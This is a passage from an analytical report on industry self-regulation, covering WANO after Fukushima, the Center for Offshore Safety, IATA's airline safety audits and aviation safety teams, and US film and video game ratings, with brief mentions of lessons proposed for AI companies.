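In both 2011 and 2012, Felgate asked his audience, "Did WANO fail?" He left the question open in his slides, but WANO acted as if it had, at least in part. It set up a commission of 14 people from operators and industry bodies, led by the head of Ontario Power Generation, and in October 2011 WANO's members unanimously backed the commission's recommendations.

Felgate's 2012 slides list twelve changes. The main ones were:

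- a peer review of each plant every four years instead of every six
- a grade or similar assessment for each plant
- a review of each member's head office within six years
- reviews that also cover emergency planning, severe accidents, stored fuel and some aspects of design
- faster reporting of events, and a check on whether WANO's own regional centres work to the same standard.

These would remove several of the differences from INPO. It is less clear how fully WANO has carried them out. WANO says on its website that it has "moved towards" reviews every four years, with a follow-up after two, and INPO's reports support this for American plants. In a later statement, WANO reported good progress on safety since Fukushima and said the twelve projects covered more than 460 plants. But most of this evidence comes from WANO itself, and it does not show what consequences a low grade has for a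 plant's owner.

WANO seems to have done less about enforcement. In 2011 Felgate expected it to hold members more accountable for their obligations, but his list of changes a year later doesn't mention this. He also described an incident at Kori, a South Korean plant, in February 2012, eleven months after Fukushima. A worker's mistake cut off outside power during refuelling, one backup generator failed to start, and the other was out for maintenance. The reactor went without cooling for 19 minutes. The station manager hid the event from the regulator and from his own head office. WANO can only pass on lessons from events that are reported.

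### The plan for an INPO for oil

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven workers died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. President Obama appointed a commission to find out how to prevent another disaster like it, and the commission soon took an interest in INPO. One of its chairmen, William Reilly, wanted a similar body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

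That August the commission heard from James Ellis, then INPO's president, and Zack Pate, who had led INPO during the Peach Bottom affair. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* quotes Ellis as saying that INPO "specifically, legally and philosophically cannot act as an advocate" for nuclear power. He also said that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems.

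The Oil Spill Commission recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's final report, argues that the oil industry's reputation, like the nuclear industry's, depends on its worst performers, and that it could easily afford inspectors. The oil industry also has experts whom the government could never match on public salaries. The oil under the seabed belongs to the public, so the government could make membership of the institute a condition of drilling there.

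The commission thought American practice could improve a great deal. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as a sign that the danger came from culture and regulation, since the work was much the same.

The commission expected that INPO's model would have to be adapted for offshore oil. Reactors stay in one place and use a few known designs, while rigs move between wells with different geology. Oil companies range from global giants to small independents, and they might worry that inspectors would pass their technical secrets to a rival or that cooperating would break antitrust law. Offshore operations also far outnumbered nuclear sites, so the commission suggested starting with the riskiest. The institute's staff would inspect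 alongside experts on loan from other companies, and companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers.

The commission was firmest about keeping the institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. The API also writes technical standards, many of which the government had adopted as regulations. People in the industry told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The API had also fought a rule that would require each offshore operator to have a full safety management system, a documented plan for finding and controlling its risks. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Nieves-Zárate, 2023) traces the fight back to 1991, when the API persuaded the government to put off the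 rule while it wrote a voluntary standard. The API opposed a mandatory rule again in 2009. The government imposed one only after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and based it on the API's standard.

The commission also insisted that self-policing should supplement regulation. It cited the electric utilities' voluntary plan for managing coal ash, which the federal environmental regulator had accepted in place of rules. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons.

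### The Center for Offshore Safety

In March 2011 the API responded to the commission by setting up the Center for Offshore Safety. It made the Center one of its own units, although the commission had ruled out putting the safety body inside the API. The API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews whatever the Center produces for companies or the public.

API members that operate offshore must join the Center. Other companies may join, but few have. Nieves-Zárate counted 18 members in March 2021, two fewer than in 2016. They included 11 of the roughly 60 operators in American federal waters and three of the 17 drilling contractors. But most members are large companies. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, checked the Center's figures against federal data and confirmed that members accounted for 78 per cent of the hours worked in 2024.

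The Center does not inspect rigs the way INPO inspects reactors. Since 2013 federal rules have required outside firms to audit each operator's safety management system, and in 2015 the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), approved the Center to accredit those firms. In 2021 the Center was still the only approved accreditor, and had accredited five firms. The operator sends BSEE the audit report and a plan to correct any faults. The rules describe the auditors as independent, but Nieves-Zárate points out that they set no requirements to keep an auditor independent of the operator.

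Accreditation improved the audits. In the first round, auditors used such different methods that BSEE could not judge how well many of the systems worked. After the second round, BSEE credited the Center with making audits more consistent. But auditors mainly worked through a checklist, and a review of the third round advised them to focus on each operator's riskiest work. The review also found that more than 60 per cent of the deficiencies fell in five areas, such as safe work practices and the condition of equipment, that had already been problems in the second round.

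BSEE has power over operators but has used it mostly against missing paperwork. In November 2013 it ordered five companies to halt operations because they had not submitted their audits and audit plans. Its 2019 enforcement policy still deals mainly with documents that operators fail to submit. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, warned that the scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation" if BSEE did not judge the quality of the audits itself.

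The Center also publishes an annual report on its members' accidents and the lessons from them, without naming the companies. The reports leave a lot out. Bud's Offshore Energy found that they recorded 3 of the 12 offshore work deaths in federal data from 2020 to 2024. Safer operations among members may explain some of the gap, but the Center recorded no deaths in 2024, when someone died during an operation for one of its members.

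The companies outside the Center matter more than their share of the work suggests. They include Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024, and Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon and employed nine of the eleven people who died on it. Even if the Center's members have a better record than non-members, that could easily be because safer companies are more likely to join.

Outside experts have given the Center mixed reviews. In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* said the industry had not yet carried out the commission's recommendation, and suggested making the Center independent of the API. It also said every company working in the Gulf should belong. The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* that he would love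 everybody to join, but that non-members could already use its tools. In 2023 the National Academies counted the Center among several "strong, positive improvements" since the disaster. However, World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* notes that the same report found safety measures too undeveloped to quantify the industry's overall risk, so we do not know whether the Center has made a major spill less likely.

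### Why Ellis thought INPO was hard to copy

Ellis later gave a talk at Stanford University on why INPO works and why other industries can't replicate it. In the slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) credits the personal involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, support from the industry, accountability, and independence. He added that the utilities shared a crisis, had a strong leader in Bill Lee of Duke Power, and faced an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

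He then said the nuclear industry was unusual because a single accident had transformed it, its companies were regional and competed little, they used "essentially identical technology", and they had no trade secrets to protect. He named oil and gas exploration among the industries that had looked into copying INPO.

| | INPO | WANO before Fukushima | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
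| Who belongs | Every licensed American operator | Every commercial operator in the world | 11 of about 60 operators, and 7 contractors and service companies (2021) |
| Who inspects | Its own staff and peers | Teams of peers | Audit firms that it accredits |
| How often | About every two years | Every six years, with 21 stations overdue | In rounds set by federal rules |
| After a bad result | Poor grade, pressure from peers, higher premium | Private report with no grade | Plan of correction sent to the federal regulator |

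Ellis's account of the industry explains less than it seems to. Both copies of INPO also followed a transforming accident, Chernobyl for the reactor operators and the Deepwater Horizon for offshore oil. WANO's members mostly sell power in different countries and have little reason to hide things from one another, yet WANO was still much weaker than INPO. American reactors were not really identical either, since the trade association had to model six common types in its own study of meltdown risk.

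Competition and secrecy are more plausible obstacles in oil. Michael Bromwich, then head of the offshore regulator, warned the commission that companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology. Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, told it that "safety is not proprietary", although he also doubted that every part of INPO would suit his industry. Members of the Center do share information on accidents under confidentiality agreements. But the Center never sent rival companies' engineers to inspect one another's rigs, so we can't tell whether secrecy would have prevented such inspections.

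The other half of Ellis's argument, about how INPO is run, fits the two cases better. A lobby group controls the Center, so it is not independent. Nobody gave the offshore industry an ultimatum, either. The commission had pointed out that the government could refuse leases to companies that stayed out, but the government did not do this. Nothing about drilling for oil made these choices unavoidable.

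INPO's members also faced financial pressure that its copies could not match. The commission reported that NEIL, the American utilities' insurer, requires a plant's owner to be an active member of INPO or to show how it will get equivalent oversight. No owner has ever tried the alternative. Neither copy had an insurer that pressed companies so hard to join. BP's accident did cost other oil companies money, because the government suspended deepwater drilling and, according to early reports, insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50 per cent. But those companies did not have to pay a fixed share of BP's bill, as the owners of American reactors would after a very large nuclear accident.

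WANO had the membership and the expert inspectors, but before Fukushima it inspected plants too rarely, examined too little, and could do almost nothing to an operator that ignored it. Its reforms since then deal mainly with how often it inspects and how much it examines. In offshore oil, the government was willing to stop companies from operating, but it used that power to make them submit audits, and the industry never built the body of expert inspectors the commission had asked for.

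## Airline safety audits and shared accident data

In 1996 two American airliner crashes killed 340 people. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007), a White House commission responded by telling the airline industry and its regulators to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent in ten years. Airlines that had not had a crash also had to help meet the target. A crash can also hurt other airlines by frightening people away from flying. Under codesharing, airlines often sell seats on a partner's flights under their own name, so a partner's crash can damage the airline that sold the ticket.

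Airlines are still less exposed to one another's accidents than reactor owners are. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) is a trade association of more than 370 airlines that carry about 85 per cent of the world's air traffic. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025, and other airlines kept flying. Passengers worried by a crash can switch to a rival airline, which may gain business as a result. Airlines also do not have to help pay a competitor's compensation bill, as reactor owners may.

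### How the airline audit works

IATA runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which examines how an airline manages and controls its operations. IATA developed the programme with help from regulators, including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). IATA recruits auditors with expertise in fields such as flight operations. They work from a manual that contained 916 standards in June 2026.

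Audits take place every two years. As IATA's *IOSA Risk-based Approach* (2022) explains, auditors used to use the same checklist for every airline. IATA has since replaced this with audits that focus on the industry's main risks and those of the particular airline. Besides checking whether an airline's safety systems meet the standards, auditors now judge how well the systems work.

According to an IATA fact sheet (2026), the 229 new-style audits in 2025 found twice as many faults on average as the old ones, although auditors checked fewer standards. The old checklist may have been too long for auditors to check each standard carefully, or the new auditors may be stricter about what counts as a fault.

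An airline has to correct the faults an audit finds to get onto IATA's registry or stay there. IATA has required the audit for membership since 2006. This guards against free riders, because an airline that drops off the registry also loses its membership.

An airline that loses its registration can also lose business. The FAA uses the audit when it decides whether a foreign airline may carry passengers for an American partner, and European and Chinese regulators use it in similar ways. This probably helps explain why 94 of the 449 airlines on the registry in May 2026 were not IATA members. The audit saves money too, because partners can rely on it instead of inspecting each other. IATA says this has avoided more than 6,400 duplicate audits. In the earlier formula, the lost business raises *F* and the savings lower *c*.

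Regulators don't always make good use of audit results. Rosenkrans (2010) describes an American airline that in September 2007 finished correcting the faults found in its audit. Some of those faults later proved relevant to an accident investigation. An FAA inspector responsible for the airline knew about the audit but had no copy of the report and thought its findings were minor. The NRC, by contrast, had required its resident inspectors to read INPO's evaluations since 1990.

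### Whether the audit makes airlines safer

Audited airlines have fewer accidents than unaudited ones. The long-run and 2022 figures below come from IATA (2023).

| Period | Accidents per million flights, audited airlines | Accidents per million flights, unaudited airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to about 2023 | 1.40 | 3.49 |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |

Unaudited airlines had 21 accidents in 2025. At the audited airlines' rate they would have had about eight, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two groups differ in other ways that affect safety, so the comparison can't establish the conclusion in IATA's fact sheet that the record "demonstrates that the implementation of global standards improves safety".

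One difference between audited and unaudited airlines is probably the aircraft they fly. Turboprops, the propeller aircraft often used on short regional routes, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.03 for jets. In the extreme case where the audit had no effect and unaudited airlines operated every turboprop flight in the world, unaudited airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and audited airlines about 1.0, which is almost the difference IATA reports. Audited airlines do fly some turboprops, so aircraft type must explain less than this. Geography may explain some of the rest. Airlines based in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights and those in North Asia had 0.16, and the two regions have very different airports and regulators.

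The record of audited airlines outside IATA also suggests a selection effect. IATA's (2026) detailed figures for 2025 list 30 accidents at audited airlines, 21 of them at IATA members, which leaves nine at audited non-members. By a rough calculation, these non-members had about six accidents per million flights, more than twice the rate of unaudited airlines. They had only one accident in each of the previous two years, so 2025 may have been unlucky. But if they flew about as much in all three years, they averaged about 2.5 accidents per million flights, close to the 2025 rate for unaudited airlines. Much of the audited group's advantage may therefore come from the kind of airline that belongs to IATA.

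No published study seems to correct for these differences. A study could usefully start with the 2006 membership rule, because it applied to all members, including any that would not have volunteered.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

An audit every two years will miss most of the mistakes that crews make. In the CircleID essay *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes flying in California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. The pilot thought the controller had given permission to enter a restricted area, but the instruction was to stay out. The aircraft briefly clipped the area and nothing else happened, but on another day the same confusion could have caused a collision.

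Pilots can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system so that pilots don't have to confess directly to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. These protections don't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

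Airlines also collect reports from their own staff. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a company with a safety management system must let employees report problems voluntarily without being punished. The company can compare these reports with data recorded on its aircraft, such as fuel levels, cabin pressure and autopilot settings.

The earlier formula relies on penalties to deter cheating. They work on a company that skips maintenance to save money, because the company chose to do it. A penalty does much less to stop a pilot from mishearing a radio call, and it gives the pilot a reason to keep quiet. It makes sense to waive penalties for honest mistakes like this, because what the industry learns from a report is usually worth more than the punishment.

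One airline may see a particular problem only once, so airlines also pool their data. In the United States they do this through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system. IATA runs international exchanges of flight data and incident reports, in which 252 airlines take part. These serve much the same purpose as INPO's collection of event reports from nuclear plants.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

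Airlines, aircraft makers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to decide which dangers to tackle first. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) traces the team's origins to several efforts that followed the 1996 crashes, including a coalition of manufacturers and airlines. In April 1998 the FAA adopted the White House commission's target of an 80 per cent cut by 2007.

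Specialist teams studied the causes of past accidents and recommended remedies. GAO's *Safer Skies Initiative Has Taken Initial Steps to Reduce Accident Rates* (2000) found that the teams had chosen their subjects well. Three problems accounted for 58 of the 85 fatal accidents in American commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997: pilots losing control, pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground or water, and accidents during approach and landing.

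The work on engine failures shows how the method was meant to operate. A heavy disk inside an engine sometimes cracks and breaks apart, sending fragments through the engine's casing. This had caused only two fatal accidents in the ten years, too few to show whether a remedy was working. But there were about 1.5 serious incidents a year, mostly caused by cracked disks. The team recommended more thorough inspections, and FAA staff expected about one in every 25,000 inspections to find a crack. The team then set out to halve the rate of serious incidents by 2007.

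Five teams were already putting remedies into practice, and GAO found that only this one had a good way to tell whether its remedies worked. The government had also not agreed on how to measure progress towards the 80 per cent target, which later led to conflicting accounts of the result.

| Who measured | What they measured | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Fatal accident rate, 1994–96 to 2005–07 | 63% |
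| FAA | Fatality risk, 1998 to 2008 | 83% |
| Arnold Barnett, MIT | Risk of death per flight, 1994–96 to 2007–09 | 85% |
| Arnold Barnett, MIT | Risk of death per flight adjusted for luck, 1995 to 2007 | 57% |

The first row is the closest to the original target, which the industry missed. In *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*, the Department of Transportation reported 0.022 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures in 2007, more than double the goal of 0.010. Even the 63 per cent may be too high. If 0.010 was an 80 per cent cut, the starting rate was about 0.050, and 0.022 is only 56 per cent below that. Still, the country's yearly average fell from six fatal accidents and 266 deaths in 1994–96 to two fatal accidents and 28 deaths in the three years to 2007.

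The FAA's figure, from its *Out Front on Airline Safety*, covers different years and measures the risk of dying instead of the number of fatal accidents. Some later accounts also changed the target. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, for example, describes the original aim as an 80 per cent cut in fatality risk, which an 83 per cent cut would meet. But the team's own slides, published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, give the original aim as a cut in the fatal accident rate.

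Barnett, writing from outside the industry and the regulator, warns in *Airlines as Baseball Players* that fatal accidents are now so rare that a few lucky years can look like a trend. He and three students therefore went through about 5,000 accidents and incidents, counting each near miss as a fraction of a crash based on how often similar events had killed passengers. By this measure, the risk fell from 1 in 6.3 million flights in 1995 to 1 in 14.8 million in 2007. Barnett acknowledges that the method requires many debatable judgements, but the result suggests that some of the 85 per cent was luck.

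None of these figures isolates the effect of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The FAA credits the improvement partly to new aircraft and regulations, so the team's share is as hard to measure as INPO's share of the improvement in nuclear plants.

The FAA later made its target much easier to meet. After it missed its 2006 goal, its administrator, Marion Blakey, told FlightGlobal that the agency would look for new ways to measure progress. From fiscal year 2008 it counted deaths per 100 million people on board, according to the FAA's *FY09 Portfolio of Goals*. The change was reasonable in that passengers care about their chance of dying. But the first year's limit was 8.7 deaths and the preliminary result was 0.42, so the death rate could have risen many times over without exceeding the limit.

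By September 2025 the limit was 4.4, according to the federal performance page *Aviation Safety*. That January, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. US airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so this collision alone probably breached the limit.

The authorities had plenty of data about the danger. *US revamps FAA aiming to improve safety oversight* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties asked why the FAA had failed for years to act on close calls with helicopters near the airport. Investigators had counted more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there since 2021. Near-miss reports are of little use if the body that can change flight routes does not act on them.

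### How much of this is self-regulation

The airline audit is mostly self-regulation. IATA publishes the standards, recruits the auditors and controls the registry, while regulators give advice and make registration more valuable. The audit has lasted more than 20 years, but the evidence on the other two tests is weaker. The comparison of accident rates comes from IATA, and it is unclear whether IATA has ever removed a large airline from the registry.

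The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is better described as joint work with a strong regulator than as self-regulation. Its members agree on safety measures by consensus and adopt them voluntarily, but the FAA is a member and can write binding rules if voluntary action fails. The industry also needed the FAA to protect pilots who report mistakes, because only the FAA can waive its own penalties.

This makes it harder to apply lessons from aviation to industries without such a regulator. Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons for AI companies, four from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to derive five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. Their evidence includes accident statistics, case histories and expert assessments, but they can't easily use it to separate the effect of voluntary programmes from that of the regulators.

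The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, also looks to aviation and nuclear power for ways to share safety information. An article in Gizmodo goes further, proposing an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team that would include both regulators and companies.

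## Film ratings in the United States

American film companies began to police themselves in the hope of avoiding government regulation, whereas nuclear operators and airlines police themselves alongside a government agency that regulates the same work. Under the Production Code, adopted in 1930 and enforced from 1934, a private office decided what a film could show. In 1968 the industry replaced the Code with age ratings. Film-makers can now show what they like, and a private board tells parents which films may not suit their children.

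### Censors, boycotts and the Production Code

Chicago's police began censoring films in 1907. By 1926 seven states and more than 100 cities had created censorship boards, according to *“G” Is for Golden* (2018), the Motion Picture Association of America's history of its ratings. The boards disagreed about what to cut, so a studio might have to edit several versions of one film. Pennsylvania's board objected even to references to pregnancy, because many children in the audience believed that storks brought babies. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films were a business and not protected as free speech, so studios could do little about the boards. They also feared that Congress would create a national board.

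In 1922 the studio heads formed an association, now called the Motion Picture Association (MPA), and hired William Hays, a former member of President Harding's cabinet, to run it. The association adopted the Production Code in 1930, but film-makers often ignored it. Like the ten firms in the earlier example, one studio could profit from a shocking film while the public blamed all of Hollywood.

Catholic boycotts changed this. In 1934 the Archbishop of Cincinnati founded the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from films that offended Christian morality. The country had about 20 million Catholics, and some Protestants joined them. That year Hays's association set up an office under Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman, to enforce the Code. A film now needed Breen's certificate, with its seal of approval, before release. Releasing a film without the certificate risked a $25,000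 fine.

The fine was small next to the cost of a major studio's feature, and losing access to cinemas was a much heavier penalty. The five largest studios had interests in only about 17 per cent of American cinemas, but these included most of the best ones. In the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, at least 70 per cent of first-run cinemas had ties to one or more of the five. A producer who refused Breen's cuts could therefore lose most of the big-city audience. Breen's office also checked films before release, so a producer had little chance of breaking the rules unnoticed.

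The Code shows that firms can enforce a scheme well and still do harm with it. It restricted the depiction of interracial relationships until 1956, and Breen used its clause about offending other countries to stop several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War.

### How the Code lost its hold

In 1948, in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, the Supreme Court found that the big studios had broken antitrust law in distributing and exhibiting films. The case led the five studios that owned cinemas to give them up. The studios' control of cinemas had made the Code enforceable, but it was also part of an illegal restraint of trade. A cinema that no studio owned could show an uncertified film if it expected the film to sell tickets.

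The studios' motive for self-regulation weakened in 1952, when the Supreme Court held in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* that the constitutional guarantee of free speech covers films. The ruling overturned a ban on *The Miracle*, a short Italian film that New York had banned as sacrilegious. Censorship boards survived, but studios had less to fear from them.

In 1953 United Artists, which owned no cinemas, released the comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal and made money. In 1959 *Some Like It Hot*, a comedy with gangsters, cross-dressing and sexual innuendo, defied the Code and became one of the year's biggest hits. In 1966 MGM, one of the association's most important members, released *Blowup* through a subsidiary without the association's approval. The Code had lasted more than 30 years, but the association could no longer enforce it against a large studio.

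### Two rulings that invited age limits

Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Johnson, took over the association in 1966 and soon decided that the Code no longer worked. Two Supreme Court decisions on 22 April 1968 made a replacement urgent.

In *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld a shopkeeper's conviction for selling magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old. It held that a state could keep sexual material from minors even if adults had a right to buy it. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, the Court struck down a Dallas ordinance that classified films as suitable or unsuitable for young people. It found the standards too vague, which left the city free to write clearer ones. Local governments now had a legal way to regulate films by age, and studios could expect many different sets of rules.

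Valenti consulted studios, unions, politicians and churches, and partnered with the cinema owners' association. The ratings began that November. The board later renamed some categories. It added PG-13 in 1984, after parents complained that *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, in which a priest tears out a man's beating heart, was rated only PG.

| Rating | Who may attend | Films rated, 1968 to September 2018 |
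|---|---|---|
| G | Anyone | 1,574 |
| PG (earlier M, then GP) | Anyone, but parents should check first | 5,578 |
| PG-13 | Anyone, with a stronger warning about children under 13 | 4,913 |
| R | Under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian | 17,202 |
| NC-17 (X until 1990) | Nobody aged 17 or under | 524 |

### How the board rates a film

The raters are parents with no other ties to the entertainment industry. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), most must have a child aged 5 to 15 when they start, and they serve for up to seven years. The board keeps most of their names secret to protect them from lobbying. Their task is to choose the rating that most American parents would choose, whatever the raters themselves think of the film.

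At least five raters watch each film, according to NBC Los Angeles. Each votes before the group discusses the film and settles the rating by a simple majority. The raters also write a short explanation, such as "intense sequences of sci-fi violence". A few kinds of content set a minimum rating. Drug use, for example, requires at least a PG-13, and a second use of a strong sexual swear word normally requires an R, although two-thirds of the raters can vote to make an exception.

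A film-maker who dislikes the rating can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal. The appeals board consists mainly of people from studios and cinema companies, who must stand aside if they have an interest in the film. They can change a rating only if two-thirds of them find it clearly wrong. By September 2018 companies had appealed 428 ratings, 1.4 per cent of the total, and won 165 of the appeals. Many film-makers who wanted a milder rating will have made cuts instead of appealing, so the small number of appeals doesn't show that film-makers were content.

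The system is only partly independent of the studios. Fees from film companies fund the board, and the head of the MPA appoints its chair with the agreement of the head of the cinema owners' association. But individual studios have no say in a film's initial rating, and the raters do not depend on a studio for their next job.

### Why cinemas turn customers away

MPA members must submit every film they plan to release in American cinemas. Other companies may release a film unrated, but most want a rating. In 2017 independent companies submitted 75 per cent of the films the board rated, up from 47 per cent in 1969. The increase is partly because there are now more independent films, but it also suggests that companies find a rating worth having.

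A rating has little effect unless cinemas enforce it, and a cinema that sells a 15-year-old a ticket for an R-rated film breaks no law. Joan Graves, the board's long-serving chair, said the cinema owners' promise to enforce the ratings had helped create the system. Cinemas therefore became gatekeepers again, this time without studio ownership.

John Fithian, then head of the cinema owners' association, told the Motion Picture Association of America that cinemas enforce film ratings for two main reasons. Their staff have to face angry parents, and owners prefer a voluntary national system to a patchwork of local laws. He said a Greek cinema manager could spend a couple of nights in jail if children got into the wrong film. Enforcement also costs cinemas fairly little, since a teenager who cannot see one film may buy a ticket for another at the same cinema.

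Cinemas became stricter when legislation looked likely. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, some media reports blamed violent films, and legislators proposed writing the ratings into law and penalizing cinemas that ignored them. In response, cinema owners announced alongside President Clinton that they would require photo identification from young people who wanted to see R-rated films. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, then sent undercover shoppers to check. The ratings were already 30 years old, so the threat of a law seems to have mattered, as it did in the studies Ogus cites.

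The heads of the two associations can also revoke a film's rating or suspend a distributor from the rating system for up to 90 days. Members are not allowed to show unrated films in American cinemas, so a suspension could delay a studio's releases by up to three months. It is unclear whether a large studio has ever been suspended.

### Whether the ratings kept legislation away

Judged by the extent of government control, film ratings did what the studios wanted. Congress has never written the ratings into law. Maryland closed the last state censorship board in 1981, and Dallas closed the last local one in 1993.

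But the courts deserve much of the credit. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a censorship board could not finally ban a film without going to court, which made censorship slower and more expensive. When the city of Kenosha, Wisconsin, tried to use the industry's ratings to keep minors out of films, a federal court struck down the ordinance in 1970. Some censorship would probably have ended even if Valenti had done nothing.

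The ratings probably mattered most in 1968 and after the Columbine shooting in 1999. The 1968 court rulings had left room for well-written age limits, so the courts alone do not explain why so few governments adopted such limits. In 1999 the industry could offer legislators much of what they wanted without a long fight over free speech. Nobody can say how many of the proposed laws would have passed without the ratings.

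### More shooting in films open to children

The board is meant to follow parents' opinions, so its standards should change over time. Drift is a failure if the standards change without a similar change in parents' opinions. The best evidence of drift concerns guns.

*Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, 2013) sampled 945 films from the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012. The researchers divided each of the 420 films released since 1985 into five-minute segments and counted the segments in which a character shot a living target. The coders did not know a film's rating or year.

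R-rated films averaged 2.15 such segments an hour, with no trend over time. The rate fell in G and PG films. In PG-13 films, it started near zero in 1985, matched or passed the rate in R-rated films from 2009, and was above the R-rated average in 2012. The Columbian reported that an update found the rate stayed higher in PG-13 films through 2015, when they had 2.63 segments an hour.

The size of the increase is less certain. Ohio State University's *Gun use in PG-13 movies has more than tripled since 1985* publicised the first study, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films* describes the same rise as more than a doubling. The sample had about 15 films a year, and fewer than a third of the top films in the mid-1980s were PG-13, so the starting rate is probably based on four or five films a year. The comparison with R-rated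 films is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that starting rate.

Violent hits also moved from R to PG-13. Between 1985–87 and 2013–15, PG-13 films rose from less than a third of the top 30 to more than half, while R-rated films fell from 40 per cent to 23 per cent. Studios have a commercial reason to prefer PG-13, because teenagers can buy a ticket without bringing an adult.

In the industry's defence, the head of the ratings board told the Associated Press that comic-book characters commit "a less realistic kind of violence that's neither graphic nor brutal". This fits the written rules, which say a PG-13 film should generally not have violence that is both realistic and either extreme or persistent, so a film can include a lot of bloodless shooting and still comply. The studies counted shootings, not how gruesome they were, so they cannot show that the raters broke their own standard.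 The researchers reply that removing the blood and suffering hides the consequences of gun violence, and that nobody has shown this makes the films less harmful to children.

Parents' opinions give each side some support. In a 2018 Nielsen survey of 1,559 parents, carried out for the industry, 84 per cent agreed that the ratings were accurate. When parents rated imaginary films, they tended to give an R for explicit, bloody violence, much as the board does. But *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2018) found that parents had not become emotionally numb to the violence in such films. They were more willing to let children watch shootings that seemed justified, but still thought the films suited children older than 13.

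That finding is more damaging because it comes from a test of the disputed films rather than a question about ratings in general. It does not show that the films should be rated R, as Romer has proposed for extreme gun violence. An R would require a 16-year-old to bring an adult, which may be stricter than parents want. The scale has no rating between PG-13 and R, and the board has rated many violent films PG-13, where they earn more. INPO, by contrast, made its standards stricter over time.

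### The dispute with Meta over "PG-13"

On 14 October 2025 Meta, which owns Instagram, announced that PG-13 ratings would guide what it showed to teenagers' accounts. The same day, the MPA's head, Charles Rivkin, objected that Meta had not consulted the association. On 28 October the MPA's lawyers sent Meta a letter telling it to stop using the term. According to Jeffrey's *MPA tells Meta to stop using the term "PG-13"*, they called Meta's claims "literally false and highly misleading" because parents watch the films to rate them, whereas Meta relies on automated moderation. The association feared that parents let down by Instagram would lose trust in film ratings too.

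Meta was close to a free rider because it stood to gain from the ratings' reputation without submitting anything to the board. It replied that it had never claimed the association's approval and that trademark law allowed it to refer to the rating by name.

The MPA could not discipline Meta, which was not a member, but it owned "PG-13" as a registered trademark. It had learned the value of registering its ratings from the X rating, which it had never registered. Pornographers gave their own films an X until the public took it to mean pornography, and the MPA replaced it with NC-17 in 1990.

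Meta changed its wording in December to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". It settled with the Motion Picture Association on 31 March 2026, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta agreed that from 15 April it would use "PG-13" much less and add a disclaimer that the association neither rates Instagram content nor endorses its settings. Meta did not have to drop the term or change what teenagers see, and no court ruled on whether it had been entitled to use the rating's name.

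## Video game ratings in the United States

When film studios adopted age ratings in 1968, they feared that many local governments would write age limits, whereas video game makers faced a single bill in Congress. In December 1993 senators held hearings on games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which one fighter could tear out another's spine, and *Night Trap*, which contained bloody attacks on scantily clad women. Senator Herbert Kohl warned the industry, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will" (Harmon, 1993).

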